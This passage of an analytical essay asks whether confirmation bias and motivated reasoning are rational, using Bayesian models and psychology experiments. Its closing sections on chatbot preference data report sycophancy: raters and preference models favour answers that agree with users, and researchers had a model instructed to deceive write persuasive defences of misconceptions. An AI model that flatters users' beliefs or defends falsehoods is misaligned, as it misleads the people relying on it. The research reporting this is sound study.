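For example, with an angle of 45 degrees and a prior of 80%, the chance of error falls from 20% to 16% after one report and to about 3% after ten. The person also needs very little memory, because the final belief depends only on the starting prior, the number of reports and the content of the last report.

These results rely on quantum probability. Brody and colleagues assume that reports from different sources have no joint probability distribution, so reading two newspapers in the opposite order can leave the reader with a different belief. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't allow this when the reports are the same. They don't claim that the brain is physically a quantum system. They cite evidence that order often affects human judgement, but the order effect could also be an error in people's reasoning, such as the forgetting described in the previous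 section. The derivation therefore doesn't show that someone who follows ordinary probability should search in this way.

The ball experiment shows that the basic conclusion doesn't depend on quantum probability, since a like-minded expert was the best choice in three of its four conditions. Brody and colleagues' larger claim is that choosing sources freely reduces errors exponentially, while using a single fixed source reduces them very slowly. In ordinary statistics, however, repeated independent reports from a fixed source also reduce errors exponentially, though more slowly if the source is weak.

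The theory also gives less clear advice when judges have few sources to choose from. In one example with two newspapers and a prior of 70%, one newspaper minimizes the chance of error and the other provides more information. Brody and colleagues assume that every source is honest, and warn that deceptive sources could exploit a preference for agreement.

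## By what standard confirmation bias is rational or an error

People who defend confirmation bias and people who condemn it often apply different standards. Fatollahi, for example, asks which evidence is worth a judge's attention, while Pilgrim and colleagues ask what a limited memory allows. The goldfish rater's decision can serve as a test case for all of these standards. The rater is 80% sure that goldfish have a three-second memory, and a check that is right 70% of the time contradicts this. The rater's confidence falls to 63%, so they still wrongly label the affirming answer as better. It is less clear that they did anything wrong in reaching that label.

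### What "bias" can mean

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, found that psychologists have applied the word "bias" to behaviour they considered irrational, rational or neither. Statisticians use the word more narrowly. A rule for estimating a quantity is biased if its average estimate, over many samples, differs from the true value. How far the estimates fall from the truth also depends on how much they vary from sample to sample:

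mean squared error = bias² + variance

A biased rule can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one if its estimates vary less.

Hahn and Harris illustrate this with the estimation of a proportion. Suppose a rater checks five of a chatbot's answers to estimate how often it is right. The unbiased estimate is the share of the five that are correct. A Bayesian who starts by considering every possible share equally likely in effect adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer, so five out of five becomes six out of seven, or 86%. This pulls every estimate towards 50%. Averaged over all possible true shares, the Bayesian estimate has a mean squared error of 0.024, compared with 0.033 for the unbiased estimate. It does worse only if the chatbot is right less than 13% or more than 87% of the time. The goldfish rater's prior likewise improves accuracy on average but reduces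 it when the truth is far from what the rater expected.

When a judge has to choose between two verdicts, "bias" can also mean demanding more evidence for one than for the other. Hahn and Harris point out that this is the best policy whenever one verdict is more likely to be right beforehand, or one mistake is worse than the other. If correct labels are equally valuable either way, the goldfish rater should choose the correction only when

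P(evidence | myth false) / P(evidence | myth true) > (prior odds of the myth) × (cost of rejecting a truth / cost of endorsing a falsehood)

If endorsing a falsehood and rejecting a truth are equally bad, the right-hand side is 4. The adverse check supplies only 2.33, so the rater should endorse the myth. If endorsing a falsehood is twice as bad, the right-hand side falls to 2, and the same rater with the same evidence should choose the correction. We therefore can't say which label was rational until someone decides how bad each error is.

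Hahn and Harris set three requirements for calling something a bias that harms accuracy: the judge must be wrong on average, not just once; this must hold across a wide range of cases; and some available procedure must do better. They conclude that, after a century of research, it is still far from clear how much of human thinking meets all three. The goldfish label on its own meets none, since a rater with a calibrated 80% prior makes fewer mistakes overall by following that prior than by following the check. The check would do better on a list containing only popular misconceptions, but such a list doesn't cover a wide range of cases.

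### Coherence and accuracy

The goldfish rater is coherent, because 63% is what Bayes' rule requires. Kelly's dogmatist, who would have stayed at 80%, is incoherent, and so is someone who agrees that the check is evidence against the myth but becomes more confident in it. That last failure seems to be rare. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) describes five experiments, with more than 10,000 people and 52 political topics, in which Wood and Porter found no instance of it.

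One reason to value coherence is its connection with accuracy. Hahn and Harris cite a scoring rule from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. For a judge who gives a claim probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. De Finetti showed that judges whose probabilities break the rules of probability get a larger penalty than necessary. Others have shown that updating by Bayes' rule gives the lowest expected penalty. After the adverse check, the rater's expected penalty is 0.233 for reporting 63% and 0.261 for staying at 80%.

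These expectations use the rater's own probabilities. Since the myth is false, the actual penalty for reporting 63% is 0.40. Someone with no opinion about goldfish, whom the check moved from 50% to 30%, would have received a penalty of only 0.09. The rater therefore did well by expected accuracy and badly by actual accuracy. Judging a single claim by actual accuracy requires already knowing the answer, but over many claims the two standards agree if the judge's prior is calibrated and they know how reliable their checks are.

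Coherence doesn't require the prior to be calibrated, or even sensible. Suppose a rater has heard the goldfish saying from 20 people and treated each as an independent witness who is right 55% of the time. Starting from 50%, that rater would become 98% confident. If all 20 were repeating the same saying, it should have counted once, and a second rater who counted it that way would be 55% confident. Both then update correctly by Bayes' rule on the adverse check, but the first is still 96% confident and endorses the myth because of the earlier counting mistake, while the second falls to 34% and chooses the correction.

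### Coherent people who move apart

Psychologists long treated attitude polarization, in which the same evidence drives opponents further apart, as a clear sign of irrationality. Ross and Anderson wrote in 1982 that it was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable". *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that perfect Bayesians can polarize too.

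They describe beliefs with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which facts affect which others. Two people may agree on all the arrows and on how strongly each fact affects the next, and differ only in their priors for the facts that no arrow points to. The same evidence can then move their beliefs about a disputed claim in opposite directions only if something else affects the evidence by a route that bypasses the claim. The networks that let people move apart also let them approach each other from opposite sides, so anyone who accepts that approaching each other is sometimes rational cannot consistently rule out that moving apart is too.

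One of their networks is based on the death-penalty experiment. It assumes that what a study finds depends partly on whether the death penalty deters murder and partly on what most experts believe, since researchers tend to find what they expect. If deterrence is real and the experts believe in it, a study finds deterrence 90% of the time. If it isn't real and the experts don't believe in it, a study finds deterrence 10% of the time. If the experts are wrong, a study is equally likely to find either result.

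Alice is 80% sure that deterrence is real, and Bob is 80% sure that it isn't. Each is also 80% sure that most experts disagree with their own view. Both read one study against deterrence and then one in favour. The chance of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% if the experts are right, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if they are wrong.

| | Chance of these two results | Alice before / after | Bob before / after |
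|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence real, experts right | 9% | 16% / 7.2% | 16% / 7.2% |
| Deterrence real, experts wrong | 25% | 64% / 80.5% | 4% / 5.0% |
| No deterrence, experts right | 9% | 16% / 7.2% | 16% / 7.2% |
| No deterrence, experts wrong | 25% | 4% / 5.0% | 64% / 80.5% |
| Belief that deterrence is real | | 80% / 87.7% | 20% / 12.3% |

The conflict between the studies suggests that the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob each believe the experts are on the other side, so each takes the conflict as support for their own view. When Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities of such networks at random, people's beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials, so the result does not depend on an unusual choice of probabilities.

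Alice and Bob become less accurate on average as they move apart. Their average penalty under de Finetti's rule rises from 0.34 to 0.39 whichever of them is right, because the rule penalises confident mistakes heavily. Hahn and Harris note that average accuracy may well improve when two sides move apart, since one of them moves towards the truth. In this example, it would improve only if the side that is right had more members or moved further.

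Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, consider a more specific cause, that people trust different sources. They use Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which unreliable sources guess. In this model, a single report can't move people's beliefs in opposite directions, because a positive report raises everyone's belief, but two conflicting reports can. Suppose the first source supports a claim and the second denies it. Alice is 60% sure that the first source is reliable and 40% sure that the second is, while Bob is 40% sure of the first and 60% sure of the second. In the paper's example, where an unreliable source supports the claim 40% of the time, Alice's belief in the claim rises from 75% to 87% and Bob's falls from 25% to 20%.

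Alice's and Bob's initial opinions of the claim don't affect the direction of these changes. If both had started at 50%, the same two reports would have moved them to 69% and 43%. If Alice had started at 25% and Bob at 75%, the reports would have brought them closer together. So people in this model polarize only if they happen to trust the source that agrees with them, perhaps because of what it told them in the past.

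Neither model explains polarization that people can predict. Dorst points out that standard Bayesian assumptions rule out such polarization, whatever people's background beliefs and however they distribute their trust. Under these assumptions, Alice could not have expected, before reading the studies, that they would make her more confident on average.

### Whether real people diverge for these reasons

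Divergence alone, then, doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. But neither Jern and colleagues nor Henderson and Gebharter claim that the people in the experiments diverged for good reasons. Jern and colleagues say only that their explanations of the death-penalty study are plausible, since nobody knows what its participants believed about experts. Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their own explanation fits that study, because the students read both reports in the same format and had no obvious reason beforehand to trust one source more than the other.

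Jern and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that supplied the background beliefs. They told 417 people about a patient with one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes, and showed them how common each disease was. Participants judged which class was more likely and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest, which belonged to the opposite class. A Bayesian would dismiss the result for the rare disease as a probable testing error and become surer of the class they already favoured.

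When participants first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the classes. Without that question, 40% or less became more certain, compared with 20% in the control condition, and the most common response was to become less certain. Participants' prior beliefs affected their responses in the direction the theory predicts, but many participants did not respond as predicted.

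The beliefs need to be specified in advance because the theory is otherwise very hard to refute. If Alice had thought it 80% likely that most experts agreed with her, the same two death-penalty studies would have lowered her confidence from 80% to 69%. If she had been undecided about the experts, it would have stayed at 80%. A researcher who could choose her opinion of the experts after seeing her response could call any of the three reactions rational. Tappin and Gadsby argue more generally that a Bayesian model with unrestricted priors and likelihoods can fit almost any data. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people reason this way, just as biased ratings of evidence are weak evidence that they don't. Tappin and Gadsby recommend measuring both people's prior beliefs and their confidence in them, so that the model makes predictions that could fail.

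### Limited memory and time

A judge might also be rational in the sense of making good use of limited memory, even if the result falls short of Bayes' rule. Pilgrim and colleagues use this standard to defend the rater who forgets how a belief depends on its source. But such memory limits don't always strengthen existing beliefs.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the disease experiment with 314 American adults. In the condition designed to polarize people, an ideal Bayesian who started at the 65% implied by the chart should have risen to 83%. About 45% of participants in that condition became more certain, compared with 31% of the control group, but average confidence rose no more than in the control group. Of the models the researchers compared, the one that fit best tracks only two hypotheses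 at a time. It predicts less polarization than the ideal model, so limited capacity seems to have kept people here from becoming as confident as the evidence warranted.

Time is the tighter limit for someone working through a queue of answers. After the adverse check, the goldfish rater expects the label to be right 63% of the time. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise this to 70%, because two adverse results are enough to change the label. If the first check had been favourable, a second could not have changed the label. A rater who is short of time should therefore check again only when the first result goes against their belief. Whether this rater was wrong to stop depends on what seven percentage points of accuracy are worth. A rater paid by the label may reasonably decide that they are not worth another two minutes, even if the developer would have paid for the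 extra accuracy.

### Benefit to a group

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that confirmation bias looks like a defect mainly because psychologists study people reasoning alone. In their view, people reason largely to produce arguments for one another, so each person can look only for points in their own favour and leave opponents to find the rest. This works if people can recognize a good argument from the other side and the group contains real disagreement, because when everyone starts out agreeing, nobody looks for the opposing case.

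Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, found a benefit of confirmation bias that doesn't depend on arguments. They simulated groups of people who share evidence while trying to find the best option, which researchers usually describe as a choice between slot machines. Suppose everyone knows that one machine pays out half the time, but nobody knows that a new one pays out 60% of the time. Ten plays of the new machine will produce four wins or fewer about one time in six. If everyone takes that unlucky result at face value, they may all go back to the old machine and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. A few people who are slow to accept results that contradict their beliefs will keep playing the new machine for longer.

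Moderate confirmation bias often improved learning in these simulations because the group kept considering a wider variety of options. A later chapter, *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026), stresses that too much bias harms learning, because people can no longer abandon bad beliefs and the group stays polarized. Even the benefit of moderate bias may depend on narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) re-examined a related finding, that groups sometimes learn better when their members communicate less, and found that it held only in a small range of conditions where learning is especially difficult. Direct tests are hard because, as Zollman (2025) notes, researchers cannot ask people to stop being influenced by confirmation bias and see how the group changes.

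Neither benefit applies to the goldfish rater. Raters who label answers separately never hear each other's arguments. A stubborn rater also doesn't test an unpopular option further, because the rater's job ends once the answer is labelled. And if most raters grew up with the same saying, their stubbornness protects the view that is already popular.

### Whose accuracy counts

Someone deciding what to believe about goldfish benefits from being right, but a rater produces labels for someone else, and the label most likely to be right may not be the most useful one.

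Suppose a developer already knows that 80% of claims of a certain kind are true, and can buy labels from either of two raters. The first combines the same 80% prior with a check that is 70% reliable, and so endorses every claim. These labels are right 80% of the time but give the developer no new information. The second rater reports only which answer the check favoured. Each report raises the developer's probability that the claim is true to 90% or lowers it to 63%, which reduces their expected penalty under de Finetti's rule from 0.160 to 0.143. The developer should therefore buy from the second rater, even though those labels are right only 70% of the time.

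If the developer had to use a rater's opinion as it stood, the more accurate opinion would be better, as with the fingerprint examiner. The conflict arises when the developer can get the prior from somewhere else, as chatbot developers often can. Other raters are likely to share a popular belief, and a language model may have learned it from its training text before anyone labelled anything, as the chatbot that wrote of "three seconds of memory" apparently had.

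One kind of error may also be worse than the other. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible treats rewarding a falsehood and rejecting a truth as equally bad. A developer worried about sycophancy may consider rewarding a falsehood twice as bad, in which case the adverse check should have been enough to change the goldfish label.

Favouring an answer they already believe does not make the rater irrational. If the instructions ask which answer is more likely to be accurate, the rater should use everything they know. A rater who reported only what their check found would be giving a judgement they did not believe. A developer who wants only the result of the check should ask for that instead.

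## Experiments that separate prior belief from wishful judgement

The defence of the goldfish rater assumes that they only want to pick the right answer, but people in many of the experiments described so far may also have wanted a particular answer to be right. For example, a student who supports the death penalty may honestly believe that it deters murder and also want this to be true. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how someone handles evidence. Both an honest prior and a wish lead people to rate evidence they agree with more highly, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which is responsible.

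### Why the two explanations look alike

Suppose one rater is 80% sure of the goldfish myth and doesn't care whether it is true. Another has evidence that justifies only 50% confidence, but has told the story at many dinners and would like it to be true. If this wish adds 1.39 to their log-odds, they will also say that they are 80% sure. However many checks the two raters then make, the same results will leave them equally confident, because

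log-odds after = (log-odds before + wish) + evidence

and an honest rater could have started with the sum in brackets.

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, uses a natural model of people who want to be accurate but also prefer one conclusion. The paper shows that every such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no preference who would hold the same beliefs after any signal. In this model, comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to information therefore cannot show whether either group is reasoning from a motive.

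Asking people for their priors doesn't solve this problem, because the second rater would report 80%, which already includes the effect of the wish. An experiment can detect a motive only if the experimenter can add or remove it, or if it changes how people treat new evidence, for example by making them ignore unwelcome results.

### Confounds in the usual experiments

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticize two common designs. In "outcome switching", participants read about a study with the same methods but a conclusion that either suits or challenges their politics. In "party cues", they read identical information endorsed by one party or the other. Researchers often attribute any difference in the ratings to political motivation. But changing the conclusion also changes how well the study fits what participants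 already believed, and changing the endorser may change how much they trust the information.

In a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan, Americans took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers, and then judged whether it was a valid measure of open-minded thinking. People on the left rated it as more valid if they had read that believers in climate change scored higher than sceptics, while people on the right did so if they had read the opposite. The difference was largest among people who had done well on the test, and many researchers took this as a sign that clever people are better at defending their side.

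Prior belief alone could produce the same ratings. Someone who thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming will expect open-minded people to accept it, so a test on which sceptics do better will look to them like a bad test of open-mindedness.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled experiments in which people judged matched information that either suited or challenged their politics, and found a similar bias among liberals and conservatives. This is good evidence that the difference in ratings is real and that both sides show it. However, pooling the studies does not remove the confound, because the average still includes whatever honest priors contributed to each study.

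Ratings can also misrepresent what people come to believe. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They criticized the research more than men or women who drank little coffee did, but they became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

### Evidence of known strength

In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured people's priors and gave them evidence of known strength. The 501 American participants judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half of the statements would favour the Democrats if true, and half the Republicans. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After each judgement, participants saw TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be right two times in three. They later judged all the statements again.

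A participant who was 60% sure of a statement and then saw TRUE should have become 75% sure. If people reason from political motives, they should update more than such benchmarks imply when the signal is welcome and less when it is unwelcome.

The researchers found little sign of this. Participants who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up close to the benchmark after both kinds of signal, while those who did badly tended, if anything, to err against their own party. High scorers were more accurate, but the association was small (a rank correlation of −0.20 between a person's score and their average distance from the benchmark). The association disappeared when they repeated the procedure with the signals hidden, so it did not come from people answering the same question inconsistently.

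In a second experiment, researchers told 1,004 participants only that the signals were right more often than not. After each signal, participants estimated how reliable the signals were, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate each person's benchmark. Participants changed their beliefs much less than their own estimates implied they should, but high scorers again treated welcome and unwelcome signals almost alike.

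This second benchmark can't detect bias in how people judge the signals' reliability. Someone who decides that the signals are unreliable because they disliked one, and then updates correctly on that opinion, will match their benchmark perfectly. The two experiments are therefore good evidence about how people combine a belief with evidence once they have decided how strong the evidence is, but weaker evidence about how they judge its strength. Tappin and colleagues also warn that none of their statements concerned issues as entrenched as gun control or affirmative action, where motives may be stronger.

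### News that should teach a Bayesian nothing

In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024), participants first gave their median guess for a quantity, the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source then told them the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and they judged whether the source was truthful.

To see why a Bayesian should learn nothing about the source, suppose that it either always tells the truth or always says the opposite. A truthful source says "higher" if the answer is higher, which the participant thinks has a 50% chance. A false source says "higher" if the answer is lower, which also has a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is

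P("higher" | truthful) / P("higher" | false) = 0.5/0.5 = 1

so the message should not affect trust in the source. Thaler's design puts even strongly opinionated people in the position of Gentzkow and Shapiro's reader with no opinion, because their opinions are already part of their median guess.

Participants still trusted messages more when they moved them towards what their politics made them want to believe. Thaler found evidence of this on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. An earlier version of the paper, *The Fake News Effect* (2020), suggests that news reminds people of what they would like to believe, and that they then use those preferred beliefs to judge the source.

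The argument depends on participants reporting their true medians. Someone might begin with even odds that a source is truthful, but privately think there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher than their stated guess. They should then put a 60% probability on the source being truthful if it says "higher" and 40% if it says "lower". Misreported medians could explain the results if people state more moderate guesses than they really believe. But the errors would have to favour each person's own party on topic after topic, so a motive seems more likely.

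### Switching a motive on

Another approach is to create the motive in the laboratory. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola says scholars now mostly agree that a test must manipulate the motive itself to succeed, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied when participants acquired a possible motive. The order of the evidence should make no difference to a Bayesian. But people who already know which conclusion they favour may pay less attention to facts against it. People who learn which conclusion suits them only after seeing the facts can't have filtered them this way.

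In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions, such as one introducing ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show participants Democrats who supported it and Republicans who opposed it, or the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposition, before or after seeing these endorsements.

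The second experiment, also with 1,500 people, left out the endorsements and assigned participants to argue in writing for or against each of three propositions, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards. The table shows how much more likely participants were to say they would vote for a proposition when their own party supported it than when the other party did, and when they had to argue for it than when they had to argue against it.

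| What participants learned | Effect if they learned it after the other information | Effect if they learned it before |
|---|---|---|
| Which party supported the proposition | 12.5 points | 11.7 points |
| Which side they had to argue | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |

An endorsement had a large effect, but the effect was no larger when the endorsement came first. The estimates rule out an order effect of more than about one point in the direction that motivated reasoning predicts. The same participants rated reasons about 10 points out of 100 more persuasive when the reasons fitted their prior opinion. People can therefore rate reasons they agree with clearly higher without any detectable sign of motivated reasoning.

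Having to argue a side, by contrast, affected people much more if they knew their side from the start. About half of the additional effect appeared while they were reading, before they wrote anything. They didn't remember the helpful information significantly better, but they were more likely to use it in their arguments.

An order effect can arise without wishful thinking, since the forgetful reader in Pilgrim and colleagues' model is also sensitive to order and has no stake in the conclusion. However, if forgetting were the cause, the endorsements should probably have shown an order effect too. A more serious problem is that people who have to defend a proposition will look for material they can use, whether or not they want the proposition to be good. The experiment shows that a goal can distort learning, but the participants' goal may have been to win the argument.

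The lack of an order effect for endorsements also has limits, because Little and Nunnari deliberately chose propositions without a settled party position. On an issue like abortion, people already know where the parties stand, so an experimenter can't choose when they find out.

### Rating an argument and changing one's mind

In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, Bardolph and Coulson (2017) asked 124 students for their opinions on six issues, including abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. Each student then rated six ordinary written arguments on each of three issues. On one issue all six arguments were in favour, on another all were against, and on the third they were evenly split. Finally, the students gave their opinions on all six issues again.

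The students rated arguments more highly if they agreed with them, and this bias was just as strong when all the arguments were on one side. But whatever they had thought beforehand, reading arguments in favour made them more favourable, and reading arguments against made them less so. The mixed set left the average opinion unchanged and did not polarize the students, although some accounts of motivated reasoning predict that it would. Students who rated an argument highly tended to move towards its conclusion, even if they had initially disagreed with it.

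Bardolph and Coulson call this strong evidence for a Bayesian account. It is evidence against a motive so strong that contrary arguments backfire, but a weaker motive might only reduce the effect of unwelcome arguments. That would be harder to detect without knowing how far each argument should have moved someone. The study also doesn't explain why the students gave biased ratings.

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann report three experiments on political claims that varied an argument's quality separately from its conclusion. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that in the first experiment, agreement with an argument affected its rating about three times as much as the argument's quality did. The third experiment included self-contradictory arguments,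 with left-wing and right-wing versions that used essentially the same sentences in a different order and reached opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

In a follow-up study, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (2025), Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues asked 112 people to rate how well the evidence in an argument supported its conclusion. On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Each step up a seven-point scale of agreement with the conclusion added 0.20 points to the rating, so people at opposite ends differed by 1.2 points. The claim that belief matters more than quality is therefore based on comparing the gap between the most extreme believers and disbelievers with the gap between these two kinds of argument. For people only two steps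 apart, belief made a difference of 0.4 points, less than quality did.

These experiments show that people's ratings depend on more than quality, but they don't show whether prior belief or wishful thinking is responsible. Given the instructions, an honest prior justifies these ratings less than it justifies the goldfish rater's, because a conclusion can be true even if the evidence offered for it is poor. One explanation that doesn't involve wishful thinking is that people fill gaps in an argument with supporting facts they already know. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues predicted that participants who did this would misremember those facts as part of the argument, but a surprise memory test didn't consistently show this. They add that an effect of prior belief isn't necessarily irrational, since some Bayesian models of argument also predict one.

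Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, measured beliefs about both a claim and its source. They told 200 Democrats and Republicans about a politician whom one prosecutor accused of taking a bribe and another prosecutor later cleared. The politician belonged to the participant's own party, the other party or no stated party. In all three cases, belief in the bribe rose by roughly eight points after the accusation and returned to about its original level after the correction. Bayesian models built from the participants' own probabilities predicted a somewhat larger rise.

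Participants lowered their opinion of the accuser by about 18 points if the politician was from their own party or had no stated party, but by only 10 if the politician was from the other party. If participants had been protecting their own side, they should have judged its accuser more harshly than the accuser of a politician with no stated party. Sanna and colleagues point out that an honest prior could explain the smaller drop for the other party. Participants already thought a bribe was more likely if the politician belonged to that party, so the accusation surprised them less.

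### Models that add a motive to Bayes' rule

A theory of motivated reasoning is easier to test if it specifies how the motive affects belief. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes that people form beliefs in two unconscious stages. They first calculate the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. They then consciously believe whichever hypothesis has the highest expected value, given the consequences of being wrong. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

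If V(accept, true) is the value of accepting a hypothesis H when it is true, and likewise for the other combinations, the person believes H when

odds of H > [V(reject, false) − V(accept, false)] / [V(accept, true) − V(reject, true)]

Suppose an oil executive's evidence makes it 70% likely that the climate is changing dramatically, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Being right is worth 1 either way, and wrongly denying climate change is worth 0. But wrongly accepting it is worth −3, because it would mean giving up good business needlessly. The executive would need odds of (1 + 3)/(1 − 0) = 4 to 1 to accept it, and so sincerely believes that the climate isn't changing dramatically. Someone for whom both mistakes are worth 0 would need odds of only 1 to 1, and would believe that it is. Hahn and Harris use the same kind of rule for choosing a verdict, but in Rigoli's model it also determines what the person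 believes.

If the executive would simply be happier in a world without climate change, this adds the same amount to V(reject, false) and V(accept, false). The two amounts cancel out, so the model does not predict that people believe whatever would be pleasant. A rival theory, in which people assign higher priors to hypotheses they like, does predict this general wishful thinking. According to Rigoli, the evidence for wishful thinking of this kind is mixed. There is less evidence that the consequences of error affect people's estimates, but it is more consistent.

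In one experiment, participants estimated the chance that a child who picked apples in an orchard would pick a poisonous one. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their estimate by building a fence than when he could do nothing. The orchard was the same in both cases, so a difference in evidence can't explain this. But participants knew that the father would act on their answer, and may have exaggerated the danger to be safe without believing their own estimates.

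Rigoli's model also illustrates Little's point about equivalence. With a threshold of 4, the executive reaches the same conclusion after any evidence as an honest sceptic with a threshold of 1 and a quarter of the executive's prior odds. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change what the executive stands to lose. If the executive sold the company and then changed their mind without learning anything new about the climate, that would be evidence of a motive.

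### Which questions leave room for a motive

No experiment has measured how much of the difference in ratings comes from priors and how much from motives, and the balance probably depends on the question. Motives seem to have little effect when people know how reliable the evidence is. Their effect is also limited when the evidence is very clear. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) studied a British survey that was under way when a video about the Partygate scandal unexpectedly came out. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government lower afterwards.

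Motives seem to matter more when people have to decide for themselves whether to trust a source on a politically charged topic, as in Thaler's experiment. Difficulty may also matter, since *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) found more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones. People with higher cognitive ability were better overall at telling true news from false, but showed more motivated reasoning on some topics. Tappin and colleagues got different results, perhaps because their participants received a simple signal and did not have to interpret a news story.

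For an everyday fact that nobody has a stake in, such as how long goldfish remember things, an honest prior can explain nearly all of raters' preference for answers they agree with. On immigration or gun laws, raters probably also want certain answers to be true. Developers could reduce the effect of priors by giving raters better evidence, but raters who want a particular answer to be true may find reasons to distrust it.

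## What preference data reveal about raters' beliefs

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge studies, news or arguments. Researchers have also released large datasets in which people judged chatbot answers, but these typically don't record what the rater believed beforehand.

### Agreement with the user in a public dataset

Sharma and colleagues carried out the founding study in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. These included which answer was more truthful, which was better written, and which fitted better with beliefs and preferences the user had stated or implied. They then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

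P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how strongly raters favour that feature when all the others are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it was not fitted to. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features captured nearly everything the larger model could predict.

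Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted it better. Truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which is a change of 0.24 in log-odds. An 80% prior adds 1.39 for a rater who chooses in proportion to their posterior. The average effect is therefore small, but the effect could be large on the few pairs where the user says something that raters have firm views about.

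### Persuasive falsehoods and corrections

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and the rest generated by GPT-4. Each prompt had a user state a misconception and ask for a comment. A model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 defences of each misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a preference model scored highest. They compared this defence with a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", and with a correction that explained the error.

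The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood above a one-line correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. The 45% figure is more informative, because a one-line correction might score below almost any well-written paragraph. Neither figure measures human raters directly, since the model was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements.

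Five crowdworkers then compared the falsehood with the explained correction for each misconception, giving 1,330 judgements. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging responses to someone else's misconception, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

A belief-driven rater would behave this way if more people believed the harder misconceptions. However, the researchers ranked difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 gave each claim, as a rough proxy for how likely a person was to believe it, and did not ask the workers what they believed. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims a probability below 1%, so most of the eight difficulty levels differ only in how far below 1% the probabilities were.

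Harder misconceptions may also be harder to check. One of the hardest was the belief that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. Many people have no opinion on this and could not find the flaw in a persuasive defence of it. In the basic model, a stronger prior and a weaker check both produce more false labels, so either could explain the trend. The workers were also asked only which answer was better, and some may not have taken this to mean more accurate.

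### Later measurements

These results come from models that are several generations old, but the HH-RLHF finding has held up. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to classify the claims in each prompt and score how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the answer that agreed more than the one that agreed less. Community Alignment, the third dataset, contains choices by annotators in five countries.

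| Claim in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the two answers tied on agreement in 40% of pairs. The more agreeable answer won 59% of the remaining pairs, close to the 56% implied by the earlier study's largest effects.

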